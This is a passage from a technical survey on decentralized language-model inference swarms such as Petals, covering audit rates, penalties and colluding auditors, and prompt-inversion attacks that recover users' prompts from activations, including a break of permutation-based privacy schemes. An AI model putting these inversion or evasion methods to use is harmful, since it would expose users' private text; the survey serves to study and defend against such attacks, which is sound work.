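Dividing a model among servers makes a fault easier to locate. The Petals client already stores activations, so another server can use them to rerun a single stage, as VeriLLM's checkers do. A mismatch narrows the dispute to one of the 22 stages without the four or five rounds of halving that this would otherwise take. The referee then has to search only that stage's operators to determine which of the two servers is wrong.

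Repeating the work can settle a dispute only if neighbouring servers sign what they send and receive, so that neither can falsely blame the other. The signed records must also cover all earlier tokens, so that the server repeating the work can rebuild the attention cache.

Neither system is ready for this use. TAO's tests used 32-bit arithmetic, while Petals servers compressed BLOOM's weights to 8 bits. RepOps guarantees identical results only when each copy of the model runs on a single card, and Arun and colleagues leave models split across several cards to future work. Splitting a model by layers keeps each sum on one card, so RepOps' fixed order of addition should still work, but this needs testing.

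*NanoZK* (2026) makes a separate proof for each layer and uses commitments to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. If every server had to prove its own layers, a missing or invalid proof would identify the server at fault. However, the measurements for a complete layer stop at a width of 128, while a GPT-3-sized model has a width of 12,288. Proving time rises steeply with width, and noze reports that the attention step took 0.9 seconds to prove at a width of 16 and 184 seconds at 256.

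A proof remains valid after the server that made it goes offline, but a dispute requires the server to keep responding to questions. In TAO, whoever misses a deadline loses that round. An honest volunteer who switches off the computer for the night could therefore lose a deposit even though the result was correct.

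## Setting audit rates and penalties

A server's owner has no financial reason to cheat if the penalty for getting caught in an audit is large enough, even if most of the server's work goes unchecked. Whoever runs the network has to decide how often to audit and how large the penalty should be.

### Spot checks in volunteer computing

Volunteer science projects faced this choice first. Sarmenta's *Studying Sabotage-Tolerance Mechanisms through Web-based Parallel Parametric Analysis and Monte Carlo Simulation* compared voting with spot-checking, in which the project repeats a random share *q* of the jobs. When a computer fails a check, the project discards and redoes all of that computer's earlier work, and bans the computer if possible. Voting at least doubles the work, while spot-checking a tenth of the jobs adds about 11 per cent.

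A saboteur who cheats on every job soon fails a check, and one who rarely cheats does little damage, so the most harmful rate of cheating lies in between. Sarmenta calculates that, at that rate, the share of accepted results that are wrong is at most about *f*/[(1 − *f*)*qne*], where *f* is the share of saboteurs, *q* is the share of jobs checked, *n* is the number of jobs each computer does in a batch, and *e* is about 2.718. With 5 per cent saboteurs, a tenth of jobs checked and 50 jobs per computer, the limit is about 0.4 per cent.

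This result depends on the ban. If saboteurs can leave after *l* jobs and return under new names, the limit rises to *f*/*ql*. For saboteurs who leave after ten jobs, the limit is 5 per cent, no better than without any checks.

Sarmenta also combined the two methods. The project estimates how likely each result is to be correct, based on matching copies and the records of the computers that produced them, and repeats the job until the estimate is high enough. In simulations with a fifth of the workers dishonest, reaching an error rate of one in a million took about three times the original work, while voting alone would have taken more than 32 times.

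These error rates apply after the project has redone the suspect work. Redoing work helps less in a chat, where the user may have acted on an answer before a later check exposes the server.

When a project pays its participants, it can also try to make cheating unprofitable. *Uncheatable Distributed Computations* (Golle and Mironov, 2001) proposes a scheme that does this with little overhead, and stronger schemes that show a participant did most of the work. *Distributed Computing with Payout* (Golle and Stubblebine) combines job assignment, checks and payments in one scheme, and assumes that participants want money.

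### Test requests

Borzunov and colleagues suggest spot-checking the servers in Petals. A few validator machines would regularly send every server random requests of different types, ban servers that answered incorrectly and possibly revoke their reward points. The requests would have to look like those of ordinary users so that servers could not detect the tests.

Borzunov and colleagues acknowledge that users could still receive wrong outputs. Suppose a server handles 2,000 requests a day, falsifies a random tenth of its outputs and receives one test a day. It would take ten days on average to fail a test, and by then it would have sent users about 2,000 false outputs.

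Gaia, a network in which each node runs a whole model, has a similar design. *Trust, But Verify* (Yuan, Campoy and colleagues, 2025) describes how approved validators ask the nodes questions from a prepared set and flag any node whose answers differ statistically from those of its peers. In a test with three models and 20 factual questions, the average distance between two models' answers was 32 to 65 times the largest variation within one model. The test did not include compressed copies of the same model, which would be harder to distinguish. The method also assumes that most nodes are honest.

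*VeriLLM* makes tests harder to recognize by using the same data format for checks and ordinary work. Another solution is to audit real jobs, chosen only after the server has delivered its results.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a server's owner cares only about average profit. Cheating on a job brings a gain *g*. An auditor checks the job with probability *a* and detects the cheating with probability *d*, and the owner then loses *L*. Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

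*a* × *d* × *L* ≥ *g*

If auditors check 1 per cent of jobs and detect 90 per cent of the cheating in those jobs, the penalty must be at least 111 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Weaker checks require larger penalties. *Seal, Then Sample* gives the example of a sampled proof for a 70-billion-parameter model that has a 3 in 161 chance of catching a single false part. The penalty must then exceed 53.7 times the gain if auditors check every job, and 537 times if they check a tenth of them.

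Cheating is particularly hard to detect with language models. *A Repeated-Game Framework for Incentives in Decentralized Infrastructure Protocols* (2026) describes enforcement as hardest in networks that audit samples of computing work, because auditors have to tell honest work from the output of a substitute that costs less to run.

### Earnings as collateral

Large penalties usually require large deposits, which would exclude many owners of a single graphics card. Lin and Zhang propose the Open Inference Market, which instead withholds each worker's recent pay. A job proceeds as follows:

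1. The gateway signs a record of the model, the settings, the price and the future round of public random numbers that will select jobs for audit.
2. The worker returns the output, and both sides sign a receipt that goes into a public log.
3. The random number for that round becomes public. Anyone can combine it with the receipt to see whether the job needs an audit, so the operator can't secretly skip audits or single out a worker.
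4. An auditor repeats the job if the draw selected it. The worker's payment stays on hold for a set period, such as seven days. If an audit confirms cheating, the worker loses all the pay on hold and any deposit.

A worker who does 2,000 jobs a day has 14,000 payments on hold once the seven-day window is full. Lin and Zhang assume that cheating on a job gains at most the full payment for it, because honest work would otherwise run at a loss. With a detection rate of 0.9 and no deposit, the condition becomes *a* × 0.9 × 14,000 ≥ 1. Auditors need to check at least one job in 12,600, or 0.16 a day. A safety factor of 2 raises this to about 0.32 a day, roughly one audit every three days.

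A busier worker has more pay at stake, so auditors can check a smaller share of its jobs. The number of audits per day stays the same, as the table shows for a safety factor of 2.

| Jobs per day | Payments on hold | Share of jobs audited | Audits per day | Audits before a new worker's window is full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,400 | 1 in 630 | 0.32 | About 16 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 1 in 6,300 | 0.32 | About 21 |
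| 20,000 | 140,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 0.32 | About 26 |

A new worker has almost nothing to lose, so an auditor always checks the first job. The worker also puts down a deposit of 0.11 payments to make up for the one audit in ten that misses cheating. The audit rate then falls as pay accumulates, to about 22 per cent by the tenth job. A worker who is caught and rejoins under a new name has to start over, so in the model Sybil identities bring no advantage.

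Owners would prefer to be paid sooner, and more audits make that possible. If auditors check one job in 1,000, half a day's pay is enough collateral for a worker who does 2,000 jobs a day.

### How false flags limit the penalty

An honest worker loses the same 14,000 payments if an audit wrongly judges a job dishonest. Suppose honest workers will accept an average loss of 1 per cent of their income from such mistakes. The audit rate times the false-flag rate times 14,000 payments must then be no more than 0.01 payments per job. Deterrence requires the audit rate times the detection rate times the same 14,000 payments to be at least one payment. An audit rate that satisfies both exists only if:

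false-flag rate ÷ detection rate ≤ tolerated loss of income ÷ gain from cheating as a share of pay

The amount on hold cancels out, so a longer window or a busier network can't make up for an inaccurate check. With a tolerated loss of 1 per cent, a gain equal to the full payment and a detection rate of 0.9, the false-flag rate must be no higher than 0.9 per cent. If the false-flag rate is 0.1 per cent, auditors could check between one in 12,600 and one in 1,400 of the example worker's jobs, but if it is 1 per cent, no audit rate works.

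Some published checks would fail this test. VeriLLM's reported false-flag rate is 1.9 per cent, nearly twice the limit, at a detection rate of 99.85 per cent. Lin and Zhang expect appeals and human review to lower the effective false-flag rate, and they would let auditors abstain when a difference is unclear.

The limit also depends on how much a worker gains by cheating. The shortcuts in *FlashProve-Next* saved at most 43 per cent of the computation. If computing costs no more than the worker's pay, the gain is at most 43 per cent of that pay, and VeriLLM's check would pass.

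But an owner can also save more by skipping the work than the network pays for it. Lin and Zhang's early network, BeeNet, pays owners $0.056 per million output tokens. By their calculation, a 350-watt card that produces 100 tokens per second uses $0.078 of electricity to produce a million tokens. An owner who avoided all the work would save 1.39 times the pay, and the highest acceptable false-flag rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.65 per cent. If the card handled several requests together and produced 400 tokens per second, the electricity would cost only $0.019 per million tokens.

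Lin and Zhang tried BeeNet but could not measure its false-flag rate. They sent sixteen requests to two models set to always choose the most probable token, and each model returned identical text every time. All the requests went to machines labelled as having the same type of card, so the test did not cover the mixed hardware of a typical swarm.

### Penalties in a split chain

Workers in the Open Inference Market run whole models, so a failed audit identifies the worker responsible. A failed audit of a chain of 22 servers doesn't show which one was at fault, and if the network withheld pay from all of them, honest servers would lose money because of dishonest ones.

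Suppose 5 per cent of servers cheat on every job. An honest server would share its chain with at least one of them in 66 per cent of its jobs, so even a perfect check would penalize it in that share of its audited jobs. The feasibility condition allows only 1 per cent, so no more than about one server in 2,100 could be dishonest.

A network that splits models therefore has to identify who is at fault before it can impose penalties. VeriLLM's stage-by-stage check makes this possible, but the audit draw comes after delivery, so someone has to keep every job's activations until then. The activations for a 640-token text on a GPT-3-sized model take up about 330 MiB, so 2,000 such jobs would need roughly 645 GiB. Several draws a day would reduce the amount stored at any one time.

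Audits also affect confidentiality. In Lin and Zhang's design, the service keeps the original input during the challenge window in case an auditor needs it. The design initially limits outside workers to jobs whose users have agreed to let strangers read the prompt.

### Servers with little to lose

Petals volunteers receive no pay, so the network has nothing to withhold and can only ban a dishonest server. Reward points could serve as collateral only if volunteers valued what they could spend them on.

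Withheld pay is also a weak deterrent against someone who wants to change a particular answer. At BeeNet's rates, a worker who produced 2,000 answers a day, each 300 tokens long, would earn about 3 cents a day and have 24 cents on hold. With one job in 6,300 audited, the expected loss from altering one answer would be about $0.00003, or twice the pay for that answer. This is enough to stop a worker from cheating to save electricity, but a false answer about a payment or a medicine could be worth far more to an attacker. A network that raised the penalty to match that value would need deposits that most volunteers could not afford.

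### Cheating repeatedly against one deposit

Many networks take only part of a server's deposit for each offence, a penalty called slashing. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) shows that this can make repeated cheating profitable even when the deterrence condition holds at the start. If the deposit is 100 units and each penalty takes 20 per cent of what remains, the first offence costs 20 units, the second 16 and the third 12.8. The saving from cheating stays the same, so a deposit that was only just large enough becomes too small after one penalty.

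Using the published settings of three networks, Shang and colleagues estimate that a provider who always cheated would earn about 1.5 to 8 per cent more than an honest one. The estimate for VeriLLM is 2.6 to 3.9 per cent. These figures assume that the initial deposit only just meets the condition, and a slightly larger deposit may be enough to remove this advantage. With 1 per cent of jobs audited, a 20 per cent penalty and roughly a 95 per cent chance that a provider is still in the network the next day, the deposit needs to be only 3.8 per cent larger. If that chance were 99.9 per cent, the deposit would need to be about three times as large, because the provider could profit from the shrinking penalties for longer.

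Taking the whole deposit removes the problem. In simulations, it left servers 84 to 87 per cent worse off than honest work would have, whichever cheating strategy they used. The Open Inference Market takes the same approach with withheld pay, although Lin and Zhang have not yet analysed their scheme as a repeated game. Shang and colleagues expect networks to keep partial penalties because full forfeiture is harsh on honest servers that the check wrongly flags.

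They propose auditing providers more often after suspicious results, increasing penalties for providers with poor records, and keeping deposits at risk for a time after a provider asks to withdraw. In simulations with a base penalty of 20 per cent, a provider cheating at the most profitable constant rate still gained 2.9 per cent, but the gain disappeared when the base penalty was 30 per cent. Their main analysis assumes accurate audits and honest auditors.

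### Auditors who skip the work or collude

Auditors may also skip work. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that no payment scheme can make honesty the best fixed strategy for both servers and auditors. If servers never cheat, auditors have no reason to work, and once auditors stop, servers can cheat without being caught.

Paying checkers only for the cheating they find requires large rewards when cheating is rare. If one job in 10,000 is dishonest and a check costs 1 unit, a checker needs at least 10,000 units per discovery to break even. A network can lower that figure by planting errors for checkers to find. With a planted error in one job out of 20, a reward of 20 units covers the cost. *It Takes Two* warns that planting errors works for lazy checkers but not necessarily for malicious ones, whose verdicts also need checking.

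*EigenAI* (2026) describes a network with two kinds of audit. In a light audit, a few randomly selected nodes repeat a job and may receive a small reward from usage fees, but they cannot impose a penalty. In a full challenge, a committee repeats the job and votes. If its members find a mismatch, the server loses its deposit, which goes to the challenger and the committee. This payment gives committee members a reason to attend to disputes, but also to find an honest server guilty.

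An auditor who colludes with a worker can approve anything that worker does. If a quarter of auditors did this and the network assigned them at random, the worker's effective detection rate would fall from 0.9 to 0.675. Auditors would then have to check 0.42 jobs a day instead of 0.32, and the highest acceptable false-flag rate would fall from 0.9 to about 0.7 per cent. Audits would not deter a worker who could choose a colluding auditor.

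### Paying for quality instead

Some networks judge the answer without checking how the server produced it, which avoids rerunning a large model and the problem of rounding differences. In *Proof of Quality* (2024), outside assessors use a scoring model to rate each question-and-answer pair. *Design and Evaluation of Cost-Aware PoQ for Decentralized LLM Inference* (2025) extends the idea by rewarding quality relative to cost.

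The scores may be unreliable, however. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested five scoring models on 2,000 answers to reading questions and summarization tasks, comparing their scores with a standard measure of word overlap with a reference answer. The best scoring model had a correlation of 0.75 with that measure, but another had a correlation of −0.49, so it tended to give worse answers higher scores. The median of all five scores had a correlation of 0.75, and the mean had 0.58.

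The scoring models in these tests also had the reference answer to compare against, which an assessor would not have for a new question from a user.

Dishonest assessors can distort the payments too. When 80 per cent of assessors deliberately lowered their scores, the average reward for running a model fell by 52 to 57 per cent, depending on how the network combined the scores. When they raised their scores, the reward rose by 39 to 45 per cent. Using the median made both effects slightly larger, since most of the scores were false.

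Even without dishonest assessors, the rewards gave little reason to run a better model. Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.541 for quality and earned an average reward of 0.682. TinyLlama, a faster model with about a third as many parameters, scored 0.205 but earned 0.630.

Proof of Quality may help a user who wants a useful answer at a low price and doesn't mind which model wrote it. It does not provide integrity, because a substitute model can also write a good answer. A fluent answer with one altered fact could score highly, and a high score doesn't show that the server still refuses the requests the named model would refuse.

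### Average deterrence and a single answer

The deterrence condition makes cheating unprofitable on average, but it doesn't limit the harm to users before an audit catches a dishonest worker. With one job in 6,300 audited and a detection rate of 0.9, a worker who cheated on every job would deliver about 7,000 false answers before being caught, which would take three and a half days at 2,000 jobs a day.

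The chance that an auditor ever checks any given one of those answers is about 0.016 per cent. The verdict may also arrive days later, since it only has to come before the worker is paid. A user with an important question therefore needs to have that answer checked before acting on it. Even then, a check with a detection rate of 0.9 would miss one false answer in ten.

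## Estimating how much of the prompt the servers can read

A server that computes correctly passes every check described so far, even if its owner keeps a copy of everything it receives. In 2023, Borzunov and colleagues advised Petals users with sensitive text to use only trusted servers or set up a private swarm, because servers that hold the first layers may recover a client's data. The warning does not mention servers further along the chain, but experiments published since 2025 give little reason to think that passing through many layers makes the text too abstract for those servers to read.

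The owner of the first server can read the prompt most easily. The Petals client sends that server the embedding of each token, and the embedding table is part of the published weights. BLOOM's table has 250,880 rows, one for each token in its dictionary, so the owner only has to find the row that matches each embedding. Later servers receive activations that other layers have already transformed, so their owners would need prompt inversion, the recovery of a user's text from activations.

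### Why activations identify the text

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in decoder-only transformers, the type of model that includes BLOOM and Llama, any two different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. This holds even though some steps inside a transformer layer discard information. Normalization, for example, rescales a list of numbers, so two lists that differ only in scale come out the same.

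The proof concerns the distance between the activations of two different prompts, which depends on the model's weights. The parts of a transformer are smooth enough (real-analytic, in mathematical terms) that this distance is either zero for all possible weights or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line on a sheet of paper. Some weights give the two prompts different activations, which rules out the first case. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of falling in that set. Each step of gradient descent, the usual training method, can stretch or bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume, so the probability that the two prompts have the same activations is still zero after training.

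The same holds at every boundary between servers. If two prompts had identical activations after layer 30, the remaining layers would turn them into identical final activations, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem requires attention in every layer, smooth functions throughout, a maximum text length, random starting weights and a finite number of limited training steps. Someone could build an exception by hand, such as by giving two tokens the same embedding. Von Strauss (2025) points out in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* that the proof also does not cover low-precision training or the common practice of capping large updates.

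Nikolaou and colleagues tested real models by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs. They counted two activations as a match if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found no matches. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 1B, again without a match.

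von Strauss found no matches in Llama 3 and Qwen models either, at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits. Petals compresses activations by about that much before sending them. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few matches, mostly in deeper layers.

### Finding the prompt that matches

The theorem shows that only one prompt fits the activations, but not how long it takes to find that prompt. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 10⁵¹⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens.

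The activations at each position depend only on that token and the ones before it, so an attacker can recover the tokens in order, which is a far smaller search than guessing the whole text at once. Anyone with the weights can also narrow the search by running guesses through the same layers to test them. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reports that on the smallest GPT-2 model, the error accumulated by the end of a prompt was about ten orders of magnitude larger for a wrong reconstruction than for a correct one. An attacker can therefore tell whether a recovered text is right without seeing the original.

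Trying every token at every position of a 100-token prompt would still take up to 12.8 million runs. Practical methods narrow down the candidates first. With a compressed Llama 3.1 8B, Nikolaou and colleagues' method tried 0.21 per cent of the dictionary on average. It recovered every token of the 10-token prompts tested, in about nine minutes per prompt. On the smallest GPT-2, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens. Ten of these were random strings, so a password is not safe just because it is unpredictable.

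Their method needs the activations at every position, and nobody has yet shown an efficient way to recover a prompt exactly from the last token's activations alone. This limitation doesn't protect swarm users, because each server receives the activations at every position of the prompt during prefill.

### How much text the attacks recovered

Qu and colleagues tested the largest models and the set-up closest to a swarm. They split Llama-65B evenly among several participants. The client ran the first part, and one of the others tried to recover the prompts, which were 150 airline reviews. With four participants, the last one recovered 88.4 per cent of the tokens in the right positions, compared with 22.8 per cent for the best earlier method. The table shows how the results changed with depth with five participants.

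| Participant trying to read the prompt | Layers already run | Tokens recovered | Names and other key terms recovered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 16 of 80 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| Third | 32 of 80 | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| Fourth | 48 of 80 | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| Fifth | 64 of 80 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

Recovery declines slowly with depth. Key terms are recovered less often than single tokens because one wrong token makes the whole term wrong. In one example, the attack got a flight number and a date wrong but reproduced the rest of the review almost word for word.

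Longer prompts are also readable. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, with an F1 score of 86.9 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the original tokens that the attack found with the share of its output that was correct. Many errors in their reconstructions were words with similar meanings, such as "boyfriend" for "friend".

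Using a larger model did not protect the prompt. With the same settings, the attack scored 88.3 on Llama 3.3 70B and 78.5 on the 8B model, although attacking the larger model took seven times as long and ten times as much memory.

Prompts were harder to recover from the end of the model. Dong and colleagues tested a 32-layer Llama 2 on 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens. Their best F1 score was 88 after two layers, 69 after 16, 75 after 24 and 56 after all 32. The share of prompts they recovered perfectly fell from 53 to 4 per cent. An F1 of 56 may still be enough to show what a prompt is about.

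Słowikowski and Majewski did much better at the last layer, but with a far smaller model and prompts of only ten tokens. They recovered 66.9 per cent of the prompts perfectly with their standard search and 97.5 per cent with a wider one. The words they failed to recover were mostly common function words, and they recovered nearly all the words that carried the meaning.

The attacks are also becoming easier to run. In *What Does the Server See?*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the client run the first five layers and used a simpler attack than earlier work. On Qwen3 models with up to 30 billion parameters, they recovered at least 98 per cent of the tokens, including those in patients' questions to doctors. Attacking the eight-billion-parameter model took 7.2 minutes per prompt on one RTX 4090 gaming card. At that rate, a volunteer could read about 200 short prompts a day if the card they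 use to serve the swarm did nothing else.

Images in a prompt can leak too. *Image Prompt Reconstruction Attacks on Distributed MLLM Inference Frameworks* (2026) describes attacks that reconstruct them from the activations of a split model, and *Inverting the Hidden* (2026) reports recovering both images and text.

### What the attacker has to know

Most of these results assume that the attacker knows the weights of all the layers the text has passed through. This is realistic in a volunteer swarm, though it would be a strong assumption for a company's secret model. Volunteers must be able to download the layers they run, and nothing stops them from downloading the rest. Petals servers also switch layers as others join and leave, so Dong and colleagues assume that each server knows the full set of weights.

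A user can keep part of a model private by adding adapters, small sets of extra weights that fine-tune it. The client gives each server only the adapters for that server's layers. Qu and colleagues tested this with Guanaco, a fine-tuned chatbot based on Llama-65B. The last of four participants still recovered 85.4 per cent of the tokens without knowing the earlier participants' adapters.

Hiding changes to the whole model helps more, at least against this kind of attack. When Dong and colleagues attacked a medical version of Llama 3 without its weights, their best F1 score on mental-health questions was 43. But they also trained a separate model to translate activations into text, a method that doesn't need the weights. For Llama 3.3 70B, it scored up to 91 on mental-health questions and 60 on programming problems, which differed more from its training text.

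This second method requires many prompts paired with their activations. A server owner in an open swarm can collect these pairs by acting as a client and sending prompts through the chain. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) also describes an attack for someone who can make only a few queries and has no collection of example prompts.

### Models with a recurrent state

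Some recent models, including Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, replace the attention cache in some of their layers with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that every new token updates. Each number mixes contributions from many tokens, so none corresponds to a particular word. The theorem also does not cover these models, because it requires attention in every layer.

*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a recurrent state reveals. The attacker knew the model, had practised on conversations with known contents, and saw only a small, noisy part of the state. The attacker could still infer private facts, the rules an application had set for its answers, and personal attributes such as the user's age. The facts and rules could be detected even after the conversation had moved on to public topics.

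The attacker was choosing between known possibilities, not recovering sentences, so the results can't be compared with the percentages above. A server in a swarm would have more information, because it holds the complete state for its own layers and also receives activations for every token.

### What else leaks while a swarm is running

Most of the experiments measure only how much of the prompt an attacker recovers. The servers can read the answer too, because the client sends every new token except the last back through the chain. An answer often repeats details from the question, which gives an attacker a second chance to recover them. In a chat, each new request normally includes the earlier messages, so a server that joins at the fifth message can read the first four.

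Each server also keeps the keys and values for all these tokens in its attention cache until the session ends. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) shows that an attacker can reconstruct a user's input from such a cache, and Fu and colleagues note that the cache of a single layer is enough. A server can delete the cache when the session ends, but the client cannot confirm that it did.

An owner who wants to keep the text can save the incoming activations, which take up much less space than the cache. For a GPT-3-sized model, a 640-token text arrives as 15 MiB of activations. A server that handled 2,000 such texts a day would need about 29 GiB to store each day's activations, or half that with 8-bit compression. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls stored or transmitted activations "a functionally lossless copy of the user's input". The owner can try to recover the text from this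 copy at any time, including years later with better methods.

Crashes increase the number of servers that can read the prompt, because each replacement server receives all the past inputs for its stage. A server that joins at the 900th token receives activations for all earlier tokens, while the server that left may still have a copy. If a client needs several servers to replace the lost layers, each of them receives the full history. Running a stage on several servers at once to compare their results also exposes the prompt to more servers.

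### What to assume about a single server

If every server can read the text, the risk in the earlier example is the 68 per cent chance that at least one of the 22 servers keeps a copy. That rises to 75 per cent if five servers drop out and five others replace them. Petals' warning about the first layers implies that the main risk comes from one server, but the chance that the first server keeps a copy is only 5 per cent.

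The evidence is weakest for servers at the end of a long chain. The last of BLOOM's 22 servers would receive activations that had already passed through about 67 of the model's 70 layers. Qu and colleagues tested no layer that deep, and Dong and colleagues' results were much worse at the last layer. None of these experiments was run on a live swarm. Added noise and other defences can also reduce recovery. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) reports reductions in attack success of up to 35 per cent.

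A user of an unprotected swarm should assume that the first server can read the prompt word for word, that any server in the middle can read about 90% or more of it, and that the last can at least tell what it is about. The same applies to the answer. Qu and colleagues told the Petals developers about their attack 60 days before publishing it and urged them to discourage users from putting sensitive information in prompts.

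## Keeping the prompt from the servers

Users who need privacy can leave sensitive text out of their prompts, choose who runs the servers, or disguise the prompt so that servers can process it without reading it. The table compares the options by what they hide, what the user has to assume, and what drawbacks they have.

| Method | What it hides from a server's owner | What the user has to assume | Main cost |
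|---|---|---|---|
| Removing sensitive details | Only those details | The rest of the text doesn't give them away | Less useful answers |
| Private swarm | Everything from outsiders, nothing from members | Every member is trustworthy | Finding enough machines |
| Blurring the activations | Some of the words | Attackers have no better method than the ones tested | Worse answers |
| Splitting the tokens among servers | Most of the prompt | The servers don't pool what they receive | More machines |
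| Secret sharing between two servers | The whole prompt | The two servers don't collude | Long delays in most systems |
| Masking with a single server | The whole prompt | The cryptography is sound | Many network round trips for each token |
| Enclaves (protected areas of a processor) | The whole prompt | The owner can't break into the hardware | Data-centre hardware |

### Sending less, or choosing the servers

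A public swarm is suitable for text that the user is willing to publish. A prompt with a few sensitive details is harder to judge. Software can replace names and other private words with similar ones before the prompt leaves the user's computer, but *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this protects only some words and not the meaning of the text. It can also spoil the answer if the task depends on a replaced word. A question about drug interactions, for example, needs the real drug names. A model on the user's own computer could rewrite the whole prompt instead, but the privacy this provides is hard to measure.

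A user whose whole text is sensitive can use only servers whose owners they trust, as Borzunov and colleagues recommend. They need to trust the owner of every server in the chain, including any replacements, because servers in the middle can recover about 90 per cent of an unprotected prompt. Running the first layers on the user's own machine helps very little, because the share of the prompt that can be recovered falls only slowly in later layers.

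A private swarm runs the same software as a public one but admits only invited machines. Several laboratories at one university could pool their graphics cards this way. For BLOOM, they would need three 80 GB data-centre cards or 22 gaming cards with 8 GB each. The answers are as fast and accurate as on a public swarm with the same machines, and members know each other, so one who cheats risks their reputation. But members can still read each other's prompts, and so can anyone who breaks into a member's computer. The group also gives up free access to strangers' hardware, the main attraction of a public swarm.

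### Adding noise to the activations

A client can add a small random number to every activation before sending it. More noise hides the text better but makes the answers worse, because every later layer works with the altered numbers. Qu and colleagues still recovered 79.5 per cent of the tokens from activations with Gaussian noise at a standard deviation of 1. They concluded that the usual defences either severely damage the generated text or add too much overhead.

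Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured both effects on Llama 2 7B. They judged the damage by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 33 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 33 equally likely tokens. On airline reviews, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced the attacker's recovery from 88.4 to 76.4 per cent and raised perplexity from 33 to 46. At 0.5, recovery fell to 17.2 per cent, but perplexity reached 2,537, which makes the model practically useless. Qu and colleagues' result isn't directly comparable, because they tested larger models with a different attack.

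*No Free Lunch Theorem for Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proves that methods that randomize the prompt can't avoid a trade-off between privacy and usefulness. A weighted sum of the lost privacy and the lost usefulness never falls below a positive constant that depends on the problem. The theorem assumes that the user sends a disguised prompt to a model whose workings are hidden. It doesn't apply to encryption or secret sharing, which can hide a prompt with little or no change to the answer.

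### Training the client to blur the text

Noorbakhsh and colleagues propose replacing random noise with trained modules called privacy adapters. The client runs the first four layers of the model and applies an adapter after each one. In one version, the adapter compresses each token's list of 4,096 numbers to 256 and then expands it again, which permanently discards some of the information. Training optimizes one network to recover the prompt and the adapters to prevent that recovery while keeping the model's predictions accurate.

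The table shows results for Llama 2 7B with medium-strength protection, against a new attacker trained on the protected activations.

| Text | Tokens recovered, no defence | Tokens recovered, adapters | Perplexity, no defence | Perplexity, adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline reviews | 92.4% | 63.4% | 33.7 | 90.1 |
| Medical notes | 88.7% | 53.7% | 25.9 | 60.1 |
| Legal documents | 96.7% | 53.8% | 7.8 | 11.9 |

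The adapters added less than 9 per cent to the running time. They protect unusual words better than common ones, and the paper's headline figure of 35 per cent partly reflects this. At the strongest setting, the attacker's recovery rate was 30 to 35 percentage points lower for other tokens than for common words and punctuation, but the attacker still recovered 54 to 58 per cent of those other, more revealing tokens.

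The same experiments show why a defence needs to be tested against an attacker not used in training. Adapters that only added a correction to the activations reduced recovery to about 50 per cent for the attacker used in training. A new attacker recovered more than 85 per cent from the same activations, because the correction had disguised the information without removing it.

Adapters would also make the client's job harder in a swarm. Four layers of BLOOM take up nearly 20 GB in 16 bits, on top of the embedding table, and someone would have to train adapters for each model. Blurring the prompt also doesn't hide the answer. The client has to get a sensible next token from the last server's activations, and the layer that converts them into probabilities is part of the published weights, so the server's owner can run it too.

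Lin and colleagues' method, AloePri, hides both the prompt and the answer by changing the prompt and the model. The client secretly renumbers the tokens in the model's vocabulary, alters the weights to match, and adds noise and other transformations to conceal the renumbering. The server runs the altered model and returns an answer that only the client can translate back. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters, accuracy fell by at most 3.5 per cent, and several known attacks recovered fewer than 5 per cent of the tokens.

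AloePri suits a company that rents servers for its own use better than it suits a swarm. A volunteer's server loads one copy of its layers and uses it for every client, but AloePri requires a separately altered copy for each secret. To use BLOOM this way, a client would have to send out 352 GB of weights before its first prompt.

### Shuffled activations

Three other schemes, PermLLM, STIP and Centaur, shuffle the activations before a server sees them. A list of 4,096 numbers has more than 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible orders, and the schemes' designers argued that nobody could find the right one. *CENTAUR* (December 2024) noted that no existing work had broken the privacy of shuffled transformer activations.

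Five months later, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) showed in *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* that prompts can be recovered from shuffled data. They tested 1,000 prompts of up to 50 tokens at six depths in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Even when both the tokens and the numbers within each token's list were shuffled, they recovered between 97.6 and 99.9 per cent of the prompts without error. Shuffling leaves the values of the numbers unchanged, and those values are distinctive enough to identify the text. The huge number of possible orders therefore provides no protection, because an attacker doesn't need to find the original one.

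Thomas and colleagues judged all three schemes insecure. *Hidden No More*, the 2025 conference version of this work, reports that the attack also works against various defences that add noise.

### Splitting the tokens among servers

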